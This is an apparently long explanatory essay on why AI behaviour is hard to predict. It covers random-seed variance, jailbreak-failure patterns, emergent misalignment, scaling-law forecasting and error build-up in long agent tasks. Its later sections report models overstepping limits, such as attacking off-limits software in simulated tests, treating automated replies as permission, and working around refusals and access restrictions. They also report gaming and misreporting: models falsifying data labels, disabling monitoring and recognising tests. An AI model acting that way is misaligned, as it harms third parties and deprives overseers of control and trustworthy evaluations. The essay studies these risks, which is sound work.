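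In the same study, the team fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' results varied more on this camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. The team also compared results across skin types for a model that classifies skin conditions, but that comparison was less conclusive because small samples could explain most of the differences.

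The team also trained five BERT models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models therefore relied on stereotypes much more than others, though their accuracy was almost the same.

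### Seeds and safety in large language models

The BERT models were small by current standards and did narrow tasks. More recent studies have looked at models that generate text. Developers first pretrain these models on a huge body of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 pretraining runs that differed only in their random seeds. Their final training penalties were within 5% of one another, but after identical fine-tuning on a further task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar cases differed by a factor of up to 7.2. Models that never learned to handle unfamiliar cases were as accurate on familiar ones as models that did. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 new seeds each. Models that had done well or badly on unfamiliar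 cases mostly did so again, and only borderline models varied much, so the outcome depended mainly on pretraining.

Refusals vary in a similar way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of 150 one-billion-parameter models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests. They then calculated the correlation of these rates between models, where 1 means that two models have the same pattern of failures. Two models from the same pretraining run, with safety training in a different random order, had a correlation of 0.98. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.81, hardly more than the 0.78 for runs on different data.

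The choice of data had more effect on how often the models failed to refuse overall. It accounted for about half of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for about a third, and the order of the safety training for the rest, though these shares are rough estimates. A developer who chooses the training data carefully can therefore influence how often a model fails, but has much less control over which requests it fails on.

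Reusing the seed didn't remove the differences. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the two new models and the original had an average correlation of only 0.84 with one another. Small differences in the arithmetic, like those that change a chatbot's answer at temperature zero, can apparently make a training run produce a different model.

The text used late in pretraining may also affect how a model behaves. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a test in which researchers split one pretraining run into branches and ended each with different text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. This final portion made up about 1% of the total. All the branches then received the same further training. According to Chang and colleagues, the branches' refusal behaviour was similar after the first stage of that training but differed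 by the end.

Fine-tuning by customers adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and data, and then tested the results with 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models more compliant with these requests, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Part of that gap probably comes from sampling, because the models seem to have run at a temperature of 0.7.

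Fine-tuning can also have a more worrying effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 openly available models, using two seeds for each. It was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, with only one seed in three, and with neither seed in the other seven. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, training on insecure code lowered the alignment score by 1.0 point out of 10 with one seed and 2.1 with the other, and only the second drop was significant. The first run may still have produced some misalignment, but a developer who had trained only that model might have concluded that it was safe.

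In other experiments, average safety scores were fairly stable across seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the success rate of harmful requests had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the share of unsafe responses differed by at most 2.3 points between two seeds, although the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points. These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues, because two models can fail equally often on different requests.

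Small improvements in a model can easily be effects of the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed. The results varied about twice as much as the test's margin of error of 3.4 points, though this estimate is very rough because there were only three runs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this variation, because it describes one finished model and retraining produces another. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the same behavioural effect. Each was significant on its own, so a researcher with a single run could have confidently reported the wrong sign.

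### Whether larger models become more alike

These differences may fade as models grow and train on broader data. If every model learned the true probabilities of human text perfectly, they would all be the same. In the image experiments, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs with unusual settings. For BiT, which was larger and was trained on far more images, the figures were 6% and 25%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* likewise found fewer conflicting diagnoses among medical models with greater capacity.

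Better models agree more on what they have mastered partly because making fewer errors leaves less room to disagree. Two models that are each wrong in 14% of cases can disagree in at most 28% of them, while two that are each wrong in 1% can disagree in at most 2%. This doesn't tell us whether they will agree on cases that are still hard or unfamiliar.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed language models of five sizes through pretraining. Models with different seeds first became more alike, as they learned how common each word is, and then moved apart as they began to use context. Later the larger ones slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started. In the larger models, predictions of common words converged, but those of rare words ended up further apart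 than before training. If this also holds for much larger models, increasing model size will remove differences mainly where training examples are plentiful, and leave them in the unusual cases where surprises are most likely.

The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used larger ones. The standard deviation between seeds of scores on a programming test was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. However, the runs differed only in their reinforcement learning, and the score was an average.

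Other studies don't support the reply. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The larger model's error rate varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points against 0.80. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs and found that accuracy was mostly stable, but the only two outliers were models of the largest size they tried. Agreement on individual answers between models with different seeds was about halfway between chance and perfect. In Chang and colleagues' study, the pretraining run had a similar effect on refusals in models with 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters.

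This is hard to settle mainly because repeating training runs is expensive. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting values, and Chang and colleagues estimate that each took about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Repeating a pretraining run at the scale of today's leading models would cost far more. The reply is plausible for average performance on common tasks, but there is little evidence for it on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Greater similarity wouldn't always be desirable either, because runs can share the same faults. The two models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment with both seeds were among the largest they tested.

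### Chance before training, ignorance afterwards

A developer about to start a training run can't say which of many possible models she will get. Before training, the outcome is effectively random. Even if she fixed the seed and every detail of the arithmetic, she would have to run the training to learn the result.

After training, every user gets the same model. Apart from the randomness of sampling, the developer is uncertain about how it handles unfamiliar cases only because she doesn't know enough about the model. When she retrains it, the random seed again affects how it turns out. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that companies call it churn when a new version changes many individual predictions without being more accurate, which can disrupt systems built around the old version.

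Stress tests reduce this ignorance by showing what a model does with chosen inputs. Inspecting its internal calculations might also reveal what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hundreds of small models trained on artificial tasks that several different rules could solve perfectly. The researchers successfully predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs by looking at which parts of familiar inputs it drew on. But when they disabled the internal patterns behind these predictions, some turned out to have been suppressing the predicted rule. An inspector can therefore correctly predict a model's behaviour without understanding what causes it.

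According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), earlier research found that the parameters of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models also fall into two separate groups, one for the models that used the shortcut and one for those that didn't. Gradually changing one model's parameters into another's keeps the error low if both models belong to the same group, but raises it if they don't. A researcher could therefore sort the models into groups without the trick sentences, but would still have to test a few models to learn which group uses the shortcut.

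Some emergent misalignment also seems to be predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a model's internal representations of various questions are from those of the harmful training examples before fine-tuning. In all 12 settings tested, the further a question was from the examples, the less likely the fine-tuned model was to give a misaligned answer to it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that internal activity before fine-tuning can predict alignment scores afterwards.

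It is unclear how much inspection could reveal about a large general-purpose model. Li and colleagues knew which rules to look for because they had designed the tasks, but a developer usually doesn't know in advance what shortcuts her model has picked up. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers it possible in principle to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data from its internals, but calls detecting failures on such data a significant challenge for current methods. Even when inspection reveals a weakness, it can't show how often users will trigger it.

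## Forecasting what the next model will do

Nobody can test or inspect a model before it is trained, so forecasts of its behaviour rely on earlier models. A forecast works if the quantity being forecast has changed in a consistent pattern from one model to the next. Average training loss usually has, but particular abilities and the tendency to misbehave change less consistently.

### What a scaling law predicts

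Researchers call the average training penalty the loss. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to a model's size, its training data or the computing power spent on training it. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published the best-known ones for language models. A common form is a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power, and developers estimate $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ from finished training runs. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and it is above zero because of chance variation in the text itself. Each doubling of $C$ shrinks the rest of the loss by the same factor.

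As a made-up example, let $L_\infty$ be 1.8, $a$ be 1.2 and $b$ be 0.1, and measure $C$ in multiples of the smallest run's computing power. The loss is 3.00 for the smallest run, 2.75 with ten times the computing power, 2.56 with a hundred times and 2.40 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase reduces the part of the loss above 1.8 by about 21%. After a series of smaller runs, a developer can fit the formula and predict the 2.40 before paying for the largest run.

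This is a real forecast of a future model, but few users care about a model's loss. A loss of 3.00 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.40 means about 9%. The developer can't tell from either number whether the model will be able to fix a program or plan a cyberattack.

### From loss to a particular ability

A model can gain an ability with almost no effect on its loss. Suppose one training token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model learns to multiply, raising the probability it assigns to these answers from 1% to 95%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.05, but the average loss over all tokens falls by less than 0.0005. Conversely, the loss can fall noticeably because a model has become slightly better at predicting common phrases.

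*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how loss and scores averaged over many subjects follow smooth curves, while performance on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow. Researchers call the last case inverse scaling.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how well loss predicts task performance. Only 39% of cases closely fit a linear scaling law, meaning a straight line after a suitable transformation of the scores. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

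Forecasting is hard partly because developers train models in several stages after the one that the scaling law describes, and each stage adds more choices. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss is a better guide when the pretraining data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss had matching abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. Developers who change the data for their next model can't count on this.

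Better forecasting methods may also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a separate neural network that predicts a model's task scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, without first averaging those losses. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were 44% better than those of a standard S-shaped curve. This suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from forecasting methods that discard information rather than from erratic behaviour in the models.

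### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models do no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and far better beyond it. Such abilities include multi-step reasoning and translating after seeing only a few examples. If these jumps are real, tests of small models may give no indication of what a larger one will be able to do.

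Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps may be artefacts of scoring. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Average penalty per token | Whole answer correct |
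|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 85% | 0.16 | 19.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, its share of fully correct 10-token answers rises more than fivefold. With 50-token answers, the same improvement would raise that share from about one in 70,000 to one in 13. A test with a hundred such questions would almost certainly show a score of zero before the improvement and several percent after it.

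The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, even if every other token is correct. Developers can use Schaeffer and colleagues' argument to forecast the jump. A developer whose last three models had per-token accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% might expect 95% from the next, and calculate that it will get about 60% of ten-token answers entirely right. But she can do this only if she has thought of the task beforehand and measured per-token accuracy on it.

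Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues took versions of models saved during training and tested them on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the results by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score. The last two change continuously, so they can't produce a jump simply by rounding partial success down to zero. On all three measures, performance improved sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain value.

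Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This would make emergence partly predictable, since a scaling law can estimate when a model will reach a given loss. But forecasters learn the critical loss from models that have already passed it.

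Some evidence also suggests that a single model can change abruptly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same point in training. This result doesn't show that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of public test results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve tests showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. However, pooling thousands of models can hide jumps. If each family of models acquires an ability at a different size, the average score rises gradually even though each family's score jumps.

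### Hundreds of training runs at each size

A typical scaling curve shows only one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size and found that both sides of the dispute had overlooked the role of chance.

In one task, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they gave the models hints about the position of each digit and had them write the answer backwards. They varied the number and width of the layers, and trained models with 200 random seeds at each size.

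At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. A curve drawn from a single seed could rise steadily or jump suddenly, depending on which group each of its models fell into. Reusing a seed at a different size didn't help, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes.

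A steadily rising chance of success can look like a jump in scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that a successful model scores 80% and an unsuccessful one scores zero.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | One developer's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

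The average rises by 16 points at each step, but a developer who trains one model per size never sees this steady rise. In the last column, the ability seems to switch on at size 3, but with different seeds it could just as easily have seemed to switch on at size 4. The developer would see a single clean jump in about 57% of cases. In about 41%, the score would fall at least once as the models grew, and she might start looking for a cause.

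In the actual experiment, both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. But there was also a real threshold, below which no models succeeded. A group of very successful models appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded. Zhao, Qin and colleagues think the threshold is the minimum size at which a model can learn the task, and argue that someone with only one run per size would probably overestimate it.

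They found a similar split in a counting task with 250 seeds per size. The model received two numbers and had to list every number from one to the other. Within a certain range of widths, wider models did worse on average, which looks like inverse scaling. The successful models kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded. A model can therefore turn out worse than its smaller predecessor because a successful run has become less likely, even while the best possible outcome improves.

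The researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest penalty on any token in an answer, averaged over the answers. This measure varies continuously with the model's probabilities, and the results still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

#### Larger models and grammar

Zhao, Qin and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they randomised part of existing ones. They took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and randomly reset its last attention layer and the part that produces token scores. Then they continued its training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the whole process 80 times for each mixture.

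With 5% MMLU data, most of the models scored close to zero. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, but a model can score lower if it doesn't answer in the required form. With 10%, the models split into a cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. Copies of a version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with 10%. Their scores also split into clusters at lower percentages, although the researchers trained only 20 copies for each of those mixtures.

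The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure, the penalty on the correct answers. In a statistical test, the probability that a single group would produce such a clear split was below 0.1%. Among weak models, the continuous measure showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. However, the general training loss of the 80 models had a distribution with one smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at the loss could not have seen that some models had failed.

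In a third example, the researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule correctly moves "does" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With six layers, most of the 80 models applied this rule almost perfectly, but some applied the first rule and scored zero. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. The larger models were more systematic but did not all learn the same rule, another case of underspecification.

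#### How far the result extends

The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence about abilities than it seems. The boundary between its clusters is at the score expected from guessing, so the clusters differ mainly in whether a model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The comparison between the two sizes is also imperfect, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice. Resetting the top of a finished model leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact, so the variation may differ from that between separate pretraining runs.

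Nobody has shown that the abilities of today's largest models cluster in this way. In the addition task, success became more likely with size. A leading model may be so far above the threshold for most familiar tasks that chance no longer matters. Chance would matter most for abilities only just within reach, which are also the ones forecasters most want to know about. If such an ability appears, a developer with one training run can't tell whether it had a 30% chance of appearing or was certain to.

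The mirage argument also remains right about many cases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues note that Schaeffer and colleagues still classed about 8% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, as emergent. Most jumps may therefore come from how the tests are scored, while a minority reflect something a model has either learned or not learned.

### How forecasts have fared

Scores that combine the results of many tests have risen at a fairly steady rate. On the Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best model's score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year would give about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167.

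Progress on single tests has been far less regular. ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best model score of 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports 62.7% with its standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a rise from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected the problem set in between.

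These two patterns are compatible because the average over many tests can rise steadily even if the score on each test jumps, as long as the jumps happen at different times. A score near zero is also a poor guide to how close a model is to succeeding. On the ten-token answers, for example, a model that gets half its tokens right scores 0.1%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The prediction soon proved wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every attempt it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

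The forecast was not quite as wrong as this suggests. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login details and had to find their own route, but the result doesn't show how they would have done from the planned starting point. AISI intends to test both starting points in the next version.

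Forecasts based on past trends have also been too low. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided, a version of the measure known as a time horizon. It reports that this length has been doubling every few months, that the doubling has sped up, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

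These missed forecasts were all too low, but there are too few of them to assume that the next one will be too low as well. The misses also depend partly on how testers measure success. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. A forecaster therefore has to predict the testing conditions as well as the model.

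### Abilities and dispositions

A model's abilities are what it can do when asked under the right conditions, while its dispositions are what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for. Developers usually want every ability to increase, and spending more on training generally helps. Dispositions don't all move in one direction like this. A new training method may remove one bad habit and introduce another, so the last model's rate of misbehaviour can be a poor guide to the next one's.

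OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, are unusually well documented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares them on many kinds of misbehaviour and includes results from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The last row of the table comes from an AISI test reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

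| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing unintended outcomes in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
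| Falsifying data labels in simulated research (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Attacking outside software in a simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In the eighth row, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, though anyone who had seen only the first seven rows would have expected Astra to do better. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had a rate of zero on the same test. Most of these tests create difficult situations and leave out the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

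#### The conditions of the AISI test

AISI gave each model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The last row counts the runs in which the model completed an attack on software outside the challenge, which nobody had asked it to do. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so no real system was at risk. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

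Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra was more careful than the older models on this one measure, but it completed more attacks.

Greater skill may explain part of the increase. The test counts only completed attacks, so a model inclined to attack but not skilled enough to finish would score zero. However, Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two models, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

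Instructions had a large effect. In an earlier AISI result reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. An operator who writes clear limits can apparently prevent most, but not all, of this behaviour. The later figure of 29.2% is well above 12%, so the rate may also depend on the version of the test. This may be true of Sol's rate as well, since OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% on what appears to be the test with the off-limits service, while the system card gives 55.4%.

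It is also unclear whether Astra would behave like this outside a simulation. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about real use. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such actions outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, in some of which models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

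The same doubt applies to the reassuring results. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's character in either direction.

#### Forecasts from replayed work

OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour under more realistic conditions. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both models produce that step, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring system then graded the results. It flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, and Sol 73 times.

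This approach uses real requests instead of invented situations, so its results should carry over better to similar work. The imitation was good but not perfect. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

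The total does not show that flags for deception and for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored became less common while flags for searching for login details became more common. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers, so the forecast applies mainly to use within the company.

Replaying old tasks can't show how a model will behave in situations that earlier models never reached. AISI designed its simulation only after models had attacked real open-source projects. In another incident, during AISI's routine comparison of two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers learn from incidents like these what to measure in the next model. AISI describes detecting failures not seen in any earlier model as an urgent and open technical question.

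## How uncertainty grows over long tasks and long deployments

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and a company may keep it running for years. An error rate that looks negligible in a short test can cause serious problems over so many steps. Their severity depends on whether the agent can recover from its errors and how much its surroundings change while it runs.

### The argument that long outputs must fail

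Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a single failed step ruins the task. All $n$ steps then succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, an agent completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this calculation in talks in 2023 to argue against models that write one token at a time. Each token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, so an answer of $n$ tokens stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. That probability shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

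The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on the error rate $e$. An answer of 1,000 tokens stays acceptable 37% of the time if $e$ is 0.1%, and 99% of the time if $e$ is 0.001%. If the error rate falls to a tenth, a model can complete answers about ten times as long at the same success rate. Models can therefore complete very long answers despite the exponential decline, provided that developers keep reducing the error rate.

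The formula also uses the same success rate for every step. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have easy steps, which each succeed 99.9% of the time, and half have hard steps, which each succeed 98.1% of the time. The average is still 99%. Over 500 steps, the agent completes 61% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 30% overall. This is far higher than the 0.7% given by $0.99^{500}$, because most of the errors fall on hard tasks that would have failed anyway.

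An answer can also differ from the expected one and still be correct. In Thinking Machines' test, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" were both correct, and programmers can usually solve a problem in many ways. LeCun's $e$ counts only tokens that leave the set of acceptable answers, so nobody can measure it by counting how often a model departs from a reference answer.

His most questionable assumption is that errors in the text can't be corrected later. A model that writes a wrong sum, checks it and corrects it has still produced an acceptable answer. So the $e$ in the formula must be the rate of errors the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate of all the errors it makes.

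### Adding recovery

To see how much correction helps, suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs each error with probability $r$ before it does damage. Each step then causes lasting damage with probability $0.01(1-r)$, and a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-0.01(1-r))^n$.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
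| 0% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Success still declines exponentially in every row, because each unrepaired error is final. The result is different if the agent can return to the right path at any later step. Let $e$ be the chance per step that an agent on the right path leaves it, and $q$ the chance per step that an agent off the path gets back. The probability that it is on the path after $n$ steps is

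$$P_n = \frac{q}{e+q} + \frac{e}{e+q}(1-e-q)^n$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the probability levels off at the first term, which doesn't depend on $n$. With $e$ at 1%, or about one error every hundred steps, and $q$ at 10%, the probability is 93.7% after 10 steps and 90.9% after 100, and it stays at 90.9% however long the task lasts.

This works only for errors that leave no permanent damage. An agent can correct a wrong figure in a draft before it submits the report, but it can't unsend an email or restore a database that has no backup. If one error in ten is irreversible, the chance of success again falls as the task gets longer, by roughly 0.1% per step. So LeCun's argument holds for irreversible errors, which an operator can make rarer by keeping backups or requiring approval for certain actions.

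### The half-life of an agent

The research organisation METR has collected the best-known data on how success declines with task length. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, giving the probability of success at every task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Both are measured in human working time, and the agent may be much faster.

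The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple model described these data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, provided that it has not failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life:

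$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to succeed on both days. This is the $p^n$ formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord took its good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

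The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. Setting $S(t)$ to 80% gives an 80% horizon of $t = h \times \ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or $0.322h$. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the horizons METR measured were doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they first reached 50%.

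The table compares the predicted 80% horizons with METR's estimates for three models from Anthropic. The figures for the first two models come from an older set of 170 tasks, and those for the third come from a newer set of 228.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated | Ratio of estimated 80% to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
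| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours 9 minutes | about 3.1 hours | at most 0.19 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is close enough to 0.322 for noise to explain the difference, but the prediction for Opus 4.5 is more than three times too high. Opus 4.5 did surprisingly well on long tasks for a model that was only average on shorter ones, so its success rate declined more gradually with task length than a half-life would predict.

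#### How far to trust the longest horizons

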